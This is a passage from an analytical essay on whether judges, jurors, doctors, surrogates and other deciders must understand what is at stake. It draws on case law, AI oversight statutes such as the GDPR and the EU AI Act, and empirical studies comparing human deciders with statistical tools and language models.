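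The decision rules out a chart that prescribes death for every first-degree murder, but not obviously a machine that read the whole file and gave due weight to the threats and the drinking. The justices' requirement is close to the duties of consideration that Grant and colleagues describe, which a sentencer can fulfil without feeling anything. The justices also said that a mandatory penalty shuts out "compassionate or mitigating factors", and one may doubt that a decider without compassion can weigh the compassionate factors. However, a matched decider would give those factors exactly the weight that a compassionate judge gives them.

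For more than a century, American jurors refused to convict some plainly guilty people when a conviction carried a mandatory death sentence. A North Carolina commission reported in 1949 that this happened "quite frequently" and produced verdicts at odds with the evidence. These jurors understood the stakes, and that understanding made their findings of fact less accurate because the law gave them no other way to act on it.

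The right to individual consideration applied only to death sentences. The three justices thought that death differs more from life imprisonment than a hundred-year term differs from one of a year or two, and that individual consideration in ordinary sentencing is usually good policy rather than a constitutional requirement. The Supreme Court confirmed this limit in 1991, when it upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing cocaine, but in 2012 it extended the right to children facing that sentence. Neither decision helps an adult getaway driver who faces a ten-year statutory minimum. If the understanding requirement covers all grave decisions, American constitutional law sets a far higher bar for "grave" than the requirement's defenders do.

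### The defendant's turn to speak

As early as 1689, English law held that a sentence could not stand if the court had not asked the convicted person whether he had anything to say. Lawyers call this right *allocution*. It began when defendants had no general right to a lawyer and could not testify. In *Green v. United States* (1961), Justice Frankfurter thought that it still had a purpose after defendants gained both rights, because a plea in the defendant's own words, with "halting eloquence", might achieve something that even an excellent lawyer could not.

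Before sentencing Theodore Green to twenty-five years for bank robbery, the judge asked, "Did you want to say something?", and Green's lawyer answered. Green lost his challenge in the Supreme Court, where four justices thought he had failed to prove that the question was not meant for him. But eight of the nine justices agreed that judges must in future leave no doubt that they are inviting the defendant himself to speak. The current federal rule, which the Fifth Circuit quotes in a later appeal, requires the judge to "address the defendant personally".

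In *United States v. Adams* (2001), the judge asked a bank robber's lawyer, instead of the defendant, whether the defendant wanted to speak before sentencing. The lawyer said no, and the judge imposed 105 months, within the 92 to 115 that the guidelines recommended. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, ordered a new sentencing, although it accepted that the right to speak is not a constitutional one.

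The opinion describes a disagreement among appeals courts that bears on the purpose of allocution. Some courts ordered a new sentencing whenever a judge had failed to ask the defendant if he wanted to speak. Others refused if he had already received the lowest possible sentence, or unless he could identify words that would probably have changed the judge's mind. A defendant who could not have received less lost nothing if allocution exists to give the judge information, but if the court owed him a hearing, it wronged him whatever he would have said. The courts that always ordered a new sentencing were in effect protecting something besides the result, and their rulings are better evidence for a duty of respect than the language about awesome responsibility.

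Even so, a judge complies with the rule if she invites the driver to address her and lets him speak, whether or not she listens.

### A risk score and the reasons beside it

A judge who sees a defendant's risk score is in a milder version of the Caldwell jurors' position, because someone else appears to have done part of the judging. Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing that the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

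In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and may not treat them as decisive in determining whether someone can be safely supervised in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a score must include a warning to the judge that, among other things, the method is secret, the score identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

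The restrictions are not entirely coherent. The court allows judges to use a low score to divert a defendant from prison, but forbids them to use scores to decide who goes there. If a judge denies a defendant diversion because he scored high, the score has in effect helped send him to prison.

The court said it wanted sentences to be individual and based on accurate information. Its warnings are meant to ensure that the judge understands the score. For example, a young, unemployed man who was first arrested at an early age and has a poor record under supervision can rate medium or high risk for violence without ever having committed a violent offence, and a judge who doesn't know this may badly misread his file. But a judge could understand COMPAS fully without knowing anything about prison. She also has to guess how far to discount a score that may be inflated, because the warnings don't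 specify this.

The duty to give independent reasons does more, because it prevents a judge from just passing on the machine's result. But it is difficult to enforce. The trial judge said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score, and any judge could say that in any case. The reasons a judge gives may also support a sentence without having led to it. Wisconsin's corrections department has a rougher check. It expects staff to disagree with the score in about one case in ten, and an official who never disagrees is probably not looking at the files.

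### Patients have to appreciate what they are told

The most direct test of whether a decision-maker understands the stakes comes from medicine. A patient must have the *capacity* to decide before he can validly accept or refuse treatment. For example, if a surgeon tells a man that he will probably die unless she amputates his infected foot, he must have this capacity for his consent or refusal to be valid. *Assessing Patients' Capacities to Consent to Treatment* (1988), by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, sets out the four abilities that American courts and doctors look for.

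- *Understanding.* He can say in his own words what she proposes to do and what is likely to happen with and without it.
- *Appreciation.* He recognises that this is true of him, and that it is his foot and his life she is talking about.
- *Reasoning.* He can compare the options in the light of what he cares about, such as staying alive or being able to walk.
- *Expressing a choice.* He can tell her what he has decided, and doesn't reverse it every few minutes for no reason.

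English law has a similar list in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. The Act does not list appreciation separately, but it requires the person to be able to "use or weigh" the relevant information.

Appreciation is the easiest ability to overlook, because a patient can lack it and still sound well informed, for example by explaining what gangrene does to people while denying that she has it. In 1978, doctors in Tennessee told Mary Northern, who was seventy-two, that gangrene in both feet would probably kill her unless they amputated. The state's Court of Appeals found her lucid and apparently of sound mind in general. She did not want to die. But she believed that her feet were black from soot or dirt and would heal by themselves, and when the judges visited her, she looked at the dead flesh and would not accept that it was dead. The court held that she could not make the decision. It added that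 it would have honoured her refusal, however unreasonable others found it, if she had grasped her condition.

A patient can appreciate a diagnosis without agreeing with it. In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada heard the case of a man with bipolar disorder who refused medication because he thought it would dull his mind. Ontario's review board had found him incapable, partly because he would not call his condition an illness. The majority held that a patient must be able to recognise that he may be affected by a condition, but is free to describe it in his own way and weigh it differently from his doctors.

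The capacity test therefore covers one of the five things people mean by understanding the stakes, knowing the consequences, and part of another, knowing why they matter. It doesn't require the man to know what life without a foot feels like or to care about his survival as much as his doctors do.

The law sets this test for patients, while doctors are examined on anatomy and drug doses, probably because the two have authority for different reasons. A patient has the right to decide because it is his life, and he keeps that right even if he decides badly. He therefore can't be tested by counting his correct decisions, so the law requires only that the choice really be his, which it can't be if he doesn't know what he is choosing. A doctor may treat him because she has the skill and he has agreed. Her skill can be tested directly, and if she has it, her patients are not harmed when she fails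 to imagine their lives.

This explanation suits an operation better than a decision a doctor makes on a patient's behalf, and even for operations the law has begun to require more of doctors. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a small woman with diabetes whose obstetrician had not mentioned a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son was born with cerebral palsy. The court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, or that the doctor should realise this particular patient would. A doctor can't comply without some idea of what matters to the patient. But the duty is to inform, and its stated purpose is to respect the patient's right to choose, so a doctor meets it by saying the right things,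 whatever the doctor feels about them.

### Deciding for someone who cannot

When a patient lacks capacity, somebody else has to decide. In much of the United States, this surrogate is usually a relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen or, if nobody knows what that is, what is best for him. English law puts the patient's best interests first, but the Mental Capacity Act requires the decider to consider the patient's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and to consult the people close to him where practicable.

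The law does not always defer to relatives who understand what a decision means. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court considered parents who wanted doctors to stop feeding their daughter Nancy through a tube, seven years after a car crash had left her in a persistent vegetative state. Although few people could have understood the stakes better than her parents, the Court allowed Missouri to demand clear and convincing evidence of what Nancy herself would have wanted, partly because even a loving family's view may differ from the patient's. The requirement was meant to establish her wishes accurately and to protect her life from a mistaken decision.

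Relatives do rather poorly by that standard. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed sixteen studies in which surrogates predicted what patients would want in imagined medical situations, and found that the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler, who was one of the reviewers, later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical tool that would estimate a patient's wishes from the preferences of similar people. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own words from sources such as emails and medical records.

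Suppose such a model predicted patients' wishes correctly 80% of the time. A father on a ventilator would then be more likely to get what he wanted if doctors followed the model's prediction than if they followed his daughter's. She understands what is at stake for him, but she may mistake her own hopes for his, an error the model can't make because it has no hopes.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that statistical predictors rely on bare correlations. Most seventy-year-old men with the patient's education may refuse ventilators, but that is not one of his own reasons for refusing one, and a surrogate is supposed to decide according to his values. The objection is weaker against a model that draws on what the patient wrote about his own mother's death. A different objection applies even if the predictions are perfect. Some patients want their family to decide and are content for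 them to get it wrong, perhaps because the family has to live with the outcome. An accurate prediction of such a patient's wishes would show that he didn't want a predictor used.

The obvious compromise is to give the daughter the prediction and leave the decision to her. English law could easily accommodate this, since the prediction would be more evidence of her father's wishes. Like the judge who thinks ten years is too long, she would then have to decide what to do when the model's prediction conflicts with her own view.

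### The doctor behind a refusal to pay

Insurers also make decisions about treatment, and several US states have recently required that a clinician make the adverse ones. Under a California law in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or other health professional who is competent in the clinical issues involved may make that judgment, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Arizona followed in July 2026 with a law that requires an insurer's medical director to review such a denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

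Arizona's wording addresses a problem that existed before AI reviewers. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with the help of a program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Every refusal had a doctor's name on it, so the process would have met a law that required only a human decision.

Both statutes are mostly about accuracy, since a specialist who reads the file is less likely to refuse a treatment the patient needs. They also give patients and regulators somebody to hold responsible. Neither requires the reviewer to understand what a refusal will mean for the patient beyond its medical effects. A cardiologist who correctly finds a drug unnecessary complies even if she never thought about the patient who hoped to get it.

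### Human oversight in Europe and in court

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. The preamble mentions the dangers of error and discrimination, but a right to put one's case to a human being also looks like a form of respect. The consent exception suggests that the duty is owed to the individual, because the individual can release others from it.

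European regulators have tried to stop organisations from evading Article 22 of the GDPR with a token human sign-off. Their guidance requires the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German company's credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. Criminal courts come under a separate directive, which requires similar safeguards when a law permits automated decisions.

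The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Its preamble says that AI may support judges but that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". It cites the risk of bias, error and opacity, and the importance of a fair trial. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, avoid trusting it too much, interpret its output correctly and override it. As in Wisconsin, the human has to understand the machine, but the Act doesn't mention understanding what the decision will do to the person it concerns.

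These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for some uses, including those in courts. Since February 2025, the EU has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

Court guidance on AI in England and Wales makes judges personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. Canada's Federal Court has promised not to use AI in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. Holding judges responsible doesn't guarantee their attention. In October 2025, two US federal judges admitted in letters to a senator that their staff had used AI tools to draft orders containing serious errors, and that the orders had gone out before the usual checks. Each judge was answerable for his order, so the senator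 knew whom to ask, but neither had given it the thought expected of a judge who signs an order.

### Weapons and "human judgement"

Purves and colleagues objected to autonomous weapons because machines can't kill for the right reasons. Diplomats have argued more about control and accountability. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on such weapons by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), but they did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks proceed by consensus, so any one government can block a result.

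A group of government experts on autonomous weapons adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to its chair, who was addressing a United Nations preparatory committee. An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to ThePrint, such control is meant to ensure that weapons which select and engage targets without human intervention comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs fighting. In *Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft's recognition that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines.

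Complying with that law requires a kind of moral judgment. An attack is unlawful if the civilian deaths it can be expected to cause would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and nobody can apply that rule without some view of how much a death matters. So the commander has to do more than list the consequences. Heyns also wanted her to think about the particular people the weapon may kill, but the law doesn't require that.

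Governments disagree about what references to control and human judgment require. Turkey put on record at the United Nations that the report's references to them create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. If that reading prevails, the references will add nothing to what the law already requires of commanders.

### Whom the law examines

Before an American federal judge accepts a guilty plea, she must make sure the defendant understands the charge, the rights he is giving up and the maximum sentence he faces. If he doesn't, his plea may be invalid. Nobody asks the judge whether she understands what the sentence means. Similarly, a doctor may question a patient closely about what losing a foot would mean to him, but no one asks the doctor whether she understands it.

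The law fairly consistently requires people who give something up, for example by waiving a trial or agreeing to the amputation of a foot, to know what they are giving up. Otherwise, they haven't really agreed to it. For people who decide about others, the law relies on qualifications, reasons and appeals. Courts examine these deciders' understanding mainly when something has gone visibly wrong, as when a prosecutor misleads a jury.

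This could mean that lawmakers don't think deciders need to understand the stakes, or equally that they took that understanding for granted. Marshall said as much about jurors in *Caldwell*, and there was little reason to write it down when every decider was human. Rules written with machines in mind should be better evidence. Several require a competent human who has the power to overrule the machine and is accountable for the result, and some require that person to understand how the machine works. California's law comes closest to requiring an understanding of the stakes because it refers to individual circumstances, but the judgment it requires is still clinical.

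The new rules support requiring a human to be responsible much more strongly than they support requiring the decider to understand what is at stake. They don't refute the understanding requirement, because a legislature that wanted understanding but couldn't measure it might well require a human decider and hope that person understood. We could tell which one the legislature valued only if it had to choose between a person who signs without thinking and a machine that understands what is at stake.

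## Studies of whether understanding leads to better decisions

A legislature might require deciders to understand what is at stake only because it expects them to make fewer mistakes. Comparing matched deciders can't test that expectation. Researchers would have to vary how well real deciders understand the stakes, keep everything else the same, and count the mistakes. Few studies come close to doing this. Most compare people who already differ in how much they know about what they are deciding, and many record only whether the decisions differ, not whose were better.

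### What capital jurors thought a life sentence meant

A prosecutor misled Bobby Caldwell's jurors about who was responsible for his death sentence, but other jurors have made similar mistakes without being misled. Researchers for the Capital Jury Project interviewed 1,198 jurors who had decided death penalty cases in 14 states. Each interview took three to four hours, according to a project investigator's affidavit published by the ACLU of Kansas (2023).

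Many jurors in capital cases did not know what the alternative to a death sentence was. In *Death by Default* (1999), Bowers and Steiner reported jurors' estimates of how long murderers not sentenced to death usually spent in prison. The median was 15 years in Alabama and 17 in California, although the alternative in both states was life without parole. The sooner jurors expected a release, the more likely they were to vote for death. If that expectation influenced their votes, some jurors voted for death to prevent a release that the law did not allow, which was a mistake by their own standards, whatever theory of just punishment one holds.

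Jurors also tended to think the decision wasn't really theirs. In North and South Carolina, eight out of ten held the defendant or the law mainly responsible for a death sentence. Hoffmann quotes the legal scholar Robert Weisberg, who compared capital jurors to the subjects of Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s. Those subjects gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Weisberg thought that capital jurors face the same kind of distressing choice in an unfamiliar setting, and that letting them believe they have no choice may be harmful.

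The researchers interviewed jurors after the trials, and a juror who voted for death has a motive to remember that the law required it or that the killer would otherwise soon have been free. The researchers also used trial transcripts where available, and interviewed judges and lawyers in some of the cases (Bowers 1995, *The Capital Jury Project*). These sources help to establish what jurors heard, but not what they believed at the time.

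Even taken at face value, the interviews mostly show the harm done when jurors don't know the consequences of their decision, and knowing the consequences is the simplest kind of understanding. A judge can supply that knowledge by telling jurors that the defendant will never be eligible for parole. Since 1994 the Supreme Court has required states to let jurors learn this when the prosecution argues that the defendant would be dangerous if released. A program with access to the statute would not need a judge to tell it.

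### Judges with daughters and judges who used to defend

The effect of closer acquaintance is hard to study because people choose most of their experiences. A judge with many poor friends probably sympathized with the poor before befriending them. Glynn and Sen (2014) avoided this problem in *Identifying Judicial Empathy* by studying judges' children, since parents don't normally choose a child's sex. Among judges with the same number of children, having a daughter is close to random.

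Glynn and Sen collected 990 cases about women's rights, mostly claims of discrimination at work, that US federal appeals courts decided between 1996 and 2002, and found family details for 224 of the judges. Judges with at least one daughter voted for the woman's side about 7 percentage points more often. Having more daughters made no further difference, and daughters made no detectable difference in about 3,000 cases drawn from all areas of law. Glynn and Sen think the most likely explanation is that fathers learn from their daughters about problems that female judges already know firsthand. But they had too few female judges to test this properly, and they could not rule out that some couples with certain views keep having children until they have a girl.

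An earlier study found that daughters had a similar effect on members of Congress, but when other researchers examined many more sessions, they found the effect only in the period the first study had covered. Judges may differ from politicians, but Glynn and Sen's result also comes from a single seven-year period, which is another reason to treat it with caution.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that daughters led judges to better decisions. Glynn and Sen recorded whether each vote favoured the woman, but not whether the law supported her. The seven-point difference could mean that daughters made their fathers more accurate, if judges without daughters were too sceptical of women's claims, or that daughters made their fathers partial, if judges without daughters were weighing those claims correctly.

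The same difficulty arises in sentencing. Public defenders, whom the state pays to represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, see a great deal of what prison does to their clients. *How Judges' Professional Experience Impacts Case Outcomes* (Harris and Sen, 2024) examined 740,786 federal charges from 2010 to 2019. Judges who had been public defenders were up to 2.5 percentage points less likely than other judges to send someone to prison, and the prison sentences they gave after a trial were about 16 months shorter. Judges who had spent longer as defenders were more lenient, which suggests that they learned something on the job, although lawyers who dislike prison may also stay in defence work longer.

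Former prosecutors were nearly 3 points *more* likely to imprison people. They too have dealt closely with crime, but more often alongside victims and police. If experience helps both groups better understand the stakes, it helps them understand different ones, and Harris and Sen's figures can't show which group comes closer to the right sentence.

Experience does not always change decisions. *How does judges' personal exposure to financial fraud affect white-collar sentencing?* reports that federal judges who owned shares in companies that had committed fraud were hardly any tougher on white-collar defendants in unrelated cases. But owning such shares is a mild way to be a victim, and the researchers allow that the most serious frauds may be an exception.

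### Doctors who understand their patients

Medicine offers a better test, because people largely agree on what counts as a good result. In *Physicians' Empathy and Clinical Outcomes for Diabetic Patients* (2011), Hojat and colleagues gave 29 American family doctors an empathy questionnaire, which asked mainly about understanding patients' perspectives, and examined the records of 891 of their patients with diabetes. Blood sugar was under good control in 56% of patients whose doctors scored high and 40% of those whose doctors scored low. In a study of 20,961 patients in Parma, Italy, Del Canale and colleagues (2012) found 4.0 acute complications per thousand patients of high-scoring doctors, compared with 6.5 per thousand for low-scoring doctors.

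These figures are probably the best evidence that understanding improves results. But they are correlations, and empathetic doctors may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how much time they spend with each patient. If empathy does improve blood sugar, it most likely does so by changing how patients behave. They may say more to a doctor who seems to understand and be more willing to follow her advice. A machine that behaved the same way might get the same benefit. Managing diabetes over several years is also quite different from deciding whether to end someone's treatment.

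The evidence about doctors who have been seriously ill is thinner. The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman interviewed some of them for *When Doctors Become Patients* (2008), and many told him that illness had changed how they saw their patients. But interviews can't show whether the doctors' patients did any better.

Vivid experience can also make decisions worse if people respond only to harms they helped cause. Choudhry and colleagues (2006) studied doctors in Ontario who prescribed warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause dangerous bleeding. After one of a doctor's patients had a serious bleed on the drug, the odds that the doctor would prescribe it to similar patients fell by 21%. When a patient who had not been given warfarin had a stroke, the doctor's prescribing did not change. A parole board might likewise remember a prisoner it released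 who went on to kill, but never think of those it detained needlessly.

### Whom deciders sympathise with

Even sincere sympathy is selective. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Batson and colleagues told students about Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. The students could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. Of the students asked to imagine her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those asked to stay objective. The first group may well have understood better what waiting meant for Sheri, but they had no similar understanding of what it meant for the children she overtook.

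Judges promise to set aside their feelings about litigants. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) tested whether judges can do this. They ran six experiments in which actual judges ruled on hypothetical cases, on matters such as medical marijuana, a strip search and credit card debt. They concluded that the judges' feelings about the litigants influenced their rulings.

People also tend to sympathize more easily with those like themselves. In *Narratives of the Death Sentence*, Fleury-Steiner drew on interviews with 66 jurors from 24 trials that ended in a death sentence, and found that white jurors often explained what had happened through stories of Black inferiority. These jurors had thought about the defendant's life, and some even saw tragedy in it, but what they took for understanding was partly a stereotype. Decision-makers can get better at this. *Can Racial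 Diversity among Judges Affect Sentencing Outcomes?* covers about twenty years of felony cases from one large American court system, in which white judges sent fewer Black defendants to prison as the share of Black judges in their courthouse rose. They may have learned from their colleagues, or just been more careful in front of them.

There is some evidence that legal training helps. The Psychologist describes a study by Sandra Baez and colleagues in which 45 judges, 60 lawyers and 64 people with no legal experience read 24 short accounts of someone causing harm. Emotive language had less effect on the judges and lawyers than on the others. This need not conflict with Wistrich and colleagues' results, because a judge may be able to discount a lurid description and still be influenced by whether she likes the person in front of her.

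### Formulas that understand nothing

Statistical rules can predict well without any grasp of what is at stake, which is evidence that such a grasp isn't essential to good decisions. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as who would break parole. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 such studies and found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and that clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview. The interview result is evidence against the view that meeting a person leads to better judgments about him, at least when the judgment is a prediction.

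The best-known legal example is Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail. Under New York law, judges had to base bail decisions only on whether the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict this from information that judges also had, such as the charge and the defendant's criminal record. They estimated that following its predictions could cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without any increase in crime. Nobody could observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on some judges releasing many more people than others despite getting similar cases.

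Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Judge AI* that many New York judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime, which they were legally required to ignore. The program therefore did better partly because it addressed only the legally relevant question. Its accuracy has no bearing on whether the judges were wrong to consider other questions, because that is a dispute about what bail is for.

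Later findings are more mixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score in randomly chosen cases. The score's recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them worse. These results are compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' New York study because the Dane County score was a simple points system, much cruder than their program. But a court that buys a risk tool because of the New York study may get one quite different from the program tested there.

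All these studies are about prediction. They are good evidence that a decision-maker can predict who will miss a court date without knowing what a night in jail is like, which is perhaps not very surprising.

### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

Posner and Saran tested a language model on a question of law instead of a prediction. They reused an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges, based on a real appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supported an army that committed atrocities. The issue on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

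Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and half received one that supported overturning it. The defendant either deeply regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His later conduct was not obviously relevant to the legal question, although a judge might conceivably treat remorse as evidence of what he had intended during the war.

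The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unsympathetic man's conviction than the remorseful man's, and the precedent had no clear effect on them. None of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran gave nearly the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination. It generally followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as had 91 law students in a later version of the experiment. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported convicting the remorseful man. GPT-4o upheld his conviction every time, whereas only about 40% of the judges did.

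Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Its answers often mentioned the man's work for reconciliation, which had moved the judges, before dismissing it, and sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions. Dismissing sympathy may well have been correct on this legal question, and the result doesn't show whether the model grasped what a conviction would mean for him.

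When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with other models and settings, 12 of 14 new runs were closer to the students than to the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ignored sympathy, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on one setting, was harder on him. Posner and Saran suggest that some of the earlier models missed the sympathetic details because they had received summaries of the longest documents. But by their own description of the experiment, those details were in the facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

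Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary case. A woman is terribly injured in a car that her friend was driving, and a court puts her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. She can recover only $250,000 of this under Kansas law, but all of it under Nebraska law. Klerman and Spamann had earlier given this case to 61 federal judges, varying where the accident happened, where the two friends lived and which state's rules governed the choice of law. In 52% of their decisions, the judges chose the law that the researchers counted as correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each did so in all 200 runs. Older models did worse, and two scored only 50%.

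The judges' departures from the law followed a pattern. The law called for the cap on damages in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%. Posner and Saran argue that judges who had read about the woman's injuries thought it unjust to deny her full compensation. If so, appreciating the stakes changed the rulings, and the change counted as error in the experiment.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may not have been errors. In half the versions, the law required judges to choose the state with the "most significant relationship" to the accident and the people involved, and listed several factors to consider. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. Posner and Saran doubt that this standard has only one correct answer, so the gap between judges and machines may be smaller than it looks.

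In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o did not judge better than the professionals, because it decided like the students and nobody thinks students make better judges. This doesn't follow, since students might be better at applying a precedent to a written problem and still be worse at nearly everything else a judge does. Posner and Saran's stronger argument is that a judge's readiness to depart from a rule can prevent results that almost everyone would regret. That readiness matters even more in sentencing. A commander's remorse is irrelevant to what "aiding" means, but many people think it should count when a court decides how long he spends in prison. If they are right, a decision-maker that always ignored remorse would be making a mistake.

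### When a person checks the machine

Many laws assume that a human reviewer who understands the case will catch a program's errors. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined bail judges who could overrule a program's recommendations. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the program would have, and most did no better than if they had picked cases to overrule at random. The other 10% did better than the program. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the program lacked, and to overreact less to dramatic events. Their success somewhat supports keeping a human in charge, but a court would first have to identify the judges who overrule the program well.

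Doctors have the opposite problem and agree too readily with a computer's advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when its suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients who were struggling to breathe. Advice from a deliberately biased program lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. Pictures showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the program did not significantly help them notice the bias.

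Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. For one group, the researchers inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice on some of the cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no inserted errors.

The radiologists surely knew what a missed cancer means, but this did not protect them, because to catch the error they had to see something on the image that contradicted the suggestion. Perhaps they would have looked harder if real patients had been waiting for the results. Even so, these experiments suggest that a reviewer can understand the stakes and still approve a wrong answer, and that skill at the task is a better safeguard.

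There is less evidence of this kind about judges who use language models, although many already do. Nearly one in four federal judges who answered a survey in December 2025 used AI tools daily or weekly, according to the ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that only 112 of the 502 judges in the sample replied, so the true share could be quite different. The largest experiment so far involved 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that judges trained to use a legal assistant built on GPT-4 resolved more cases. That is a real benefit in a country with more than two million cases pending, but the number of cases resolved doesn't show whether decisions improved, since a judge who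 approved every draft unread would also resolve more cases.

### Sentences that nobody can mark right or wrong

Comparing error rates, as in the example of the parole service, requires counting errors, and nobody can do that for the length of prison sentences. In 1974 Partridge and Eldridge published a study in which 50 federal judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont read the same case files and proposed sentences. For one man convicted of extortion, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Some of these judges must have been badly wrong, but nobody could tell from the study which ones.

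Researchers can get around this by treating what judges usually do as the right answer. Posner and Saran observe that people generally evaluate language models by how well they reproduce human decisions. Suppose nine judges in ten would give the getaway driver ten years, and the tenth would give him four because she sees why it matters that he didn't know about the gun. A program that outputs ten years agrees with 90% of the judges, while the tenth judge agrees with none of her colleagues. If she is right, the program scores higher than she does even though her decision is better.

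Consistency is easier to measure, and it has some value, since no defendant should get seventeen extra years because of the courtroom he was sent to. But a consistent decider can still be wrong every time. Half the judges might give the driver three years and half nine, while a program always gives twelve. If he deserves five years, the judges are wrong by three years on average and the program by seven. If he deserves twelve, the judges are wrong by six years on average and the program is exactly right. The sentences are the same in both cases, so no one could tell which decider is better by collecting more data about them.

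## Experiments on how people react to a decider that does not understand

A court needs people to accept its sentences as fair, even when nobody can determine whether a sentence is right or wrong. Researchers have presented machine decisions to tens of thousands of people to see whether they would accept them as fair.

### Driving, parole, surgery and war

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of people in the United States and Canada. Participants usually preferred human deciders to machines. In most of the studies, each participant read about either a person or a machine making a decision and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decider to make it.

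| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
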